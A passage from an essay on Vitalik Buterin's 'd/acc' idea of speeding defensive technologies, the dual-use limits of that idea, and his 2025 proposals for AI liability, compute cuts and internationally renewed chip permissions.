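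Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took a middle position in "My Techno-Optimism" (2023), which he wrote partly in response to Andreessen. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually leads to deaths. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit doesn't reliably lead in the right direction. He proposes speeding up technologies that make it easier for people to protect themselves than to attack or dominate others, an approach he calls "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential.

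His examples include better vaccines, air filters that stop infections from spreading indoors, software mathematically proven to be secure, and tools that help people judge what is true online. Societies with strong defences of this kind have less need for a powerful authority to keep order. He argues that Switzerland's mountains made it easier to defend and helped it stay free and decentralised. This approach also requires much less control than a singleton or a worldwide pause would. Funders, researchers and governments could each begin alone, without needing to know where the process ends.

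Von Neumann objected to bans because useful and harmful techniques lie close together, and the same problem affects such plans. In Kurzweil's example, a drone that takes medicine to a hospital could later carry a bomb there. An air filter is hard to misuse, but AI is about as general as a technology can be. A system that finds software weaknesses for engineers to repair will also find them for a thief. Markets also tend to supply less defensive technology than people would want, because those who pay for it also protect people who don't. A person who filters the air in her shop, for example, protects strangers who will never know it.

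Buterin recognised that defence might not come soon enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested holding AI developers or users legally liable for harm and, if that wasn't enough, being ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines could contain chips that stop working unless three international bodies renew permission every week. He wanted the permission to cover all such machines or none, so that nobody could use the system to favour one company or country.
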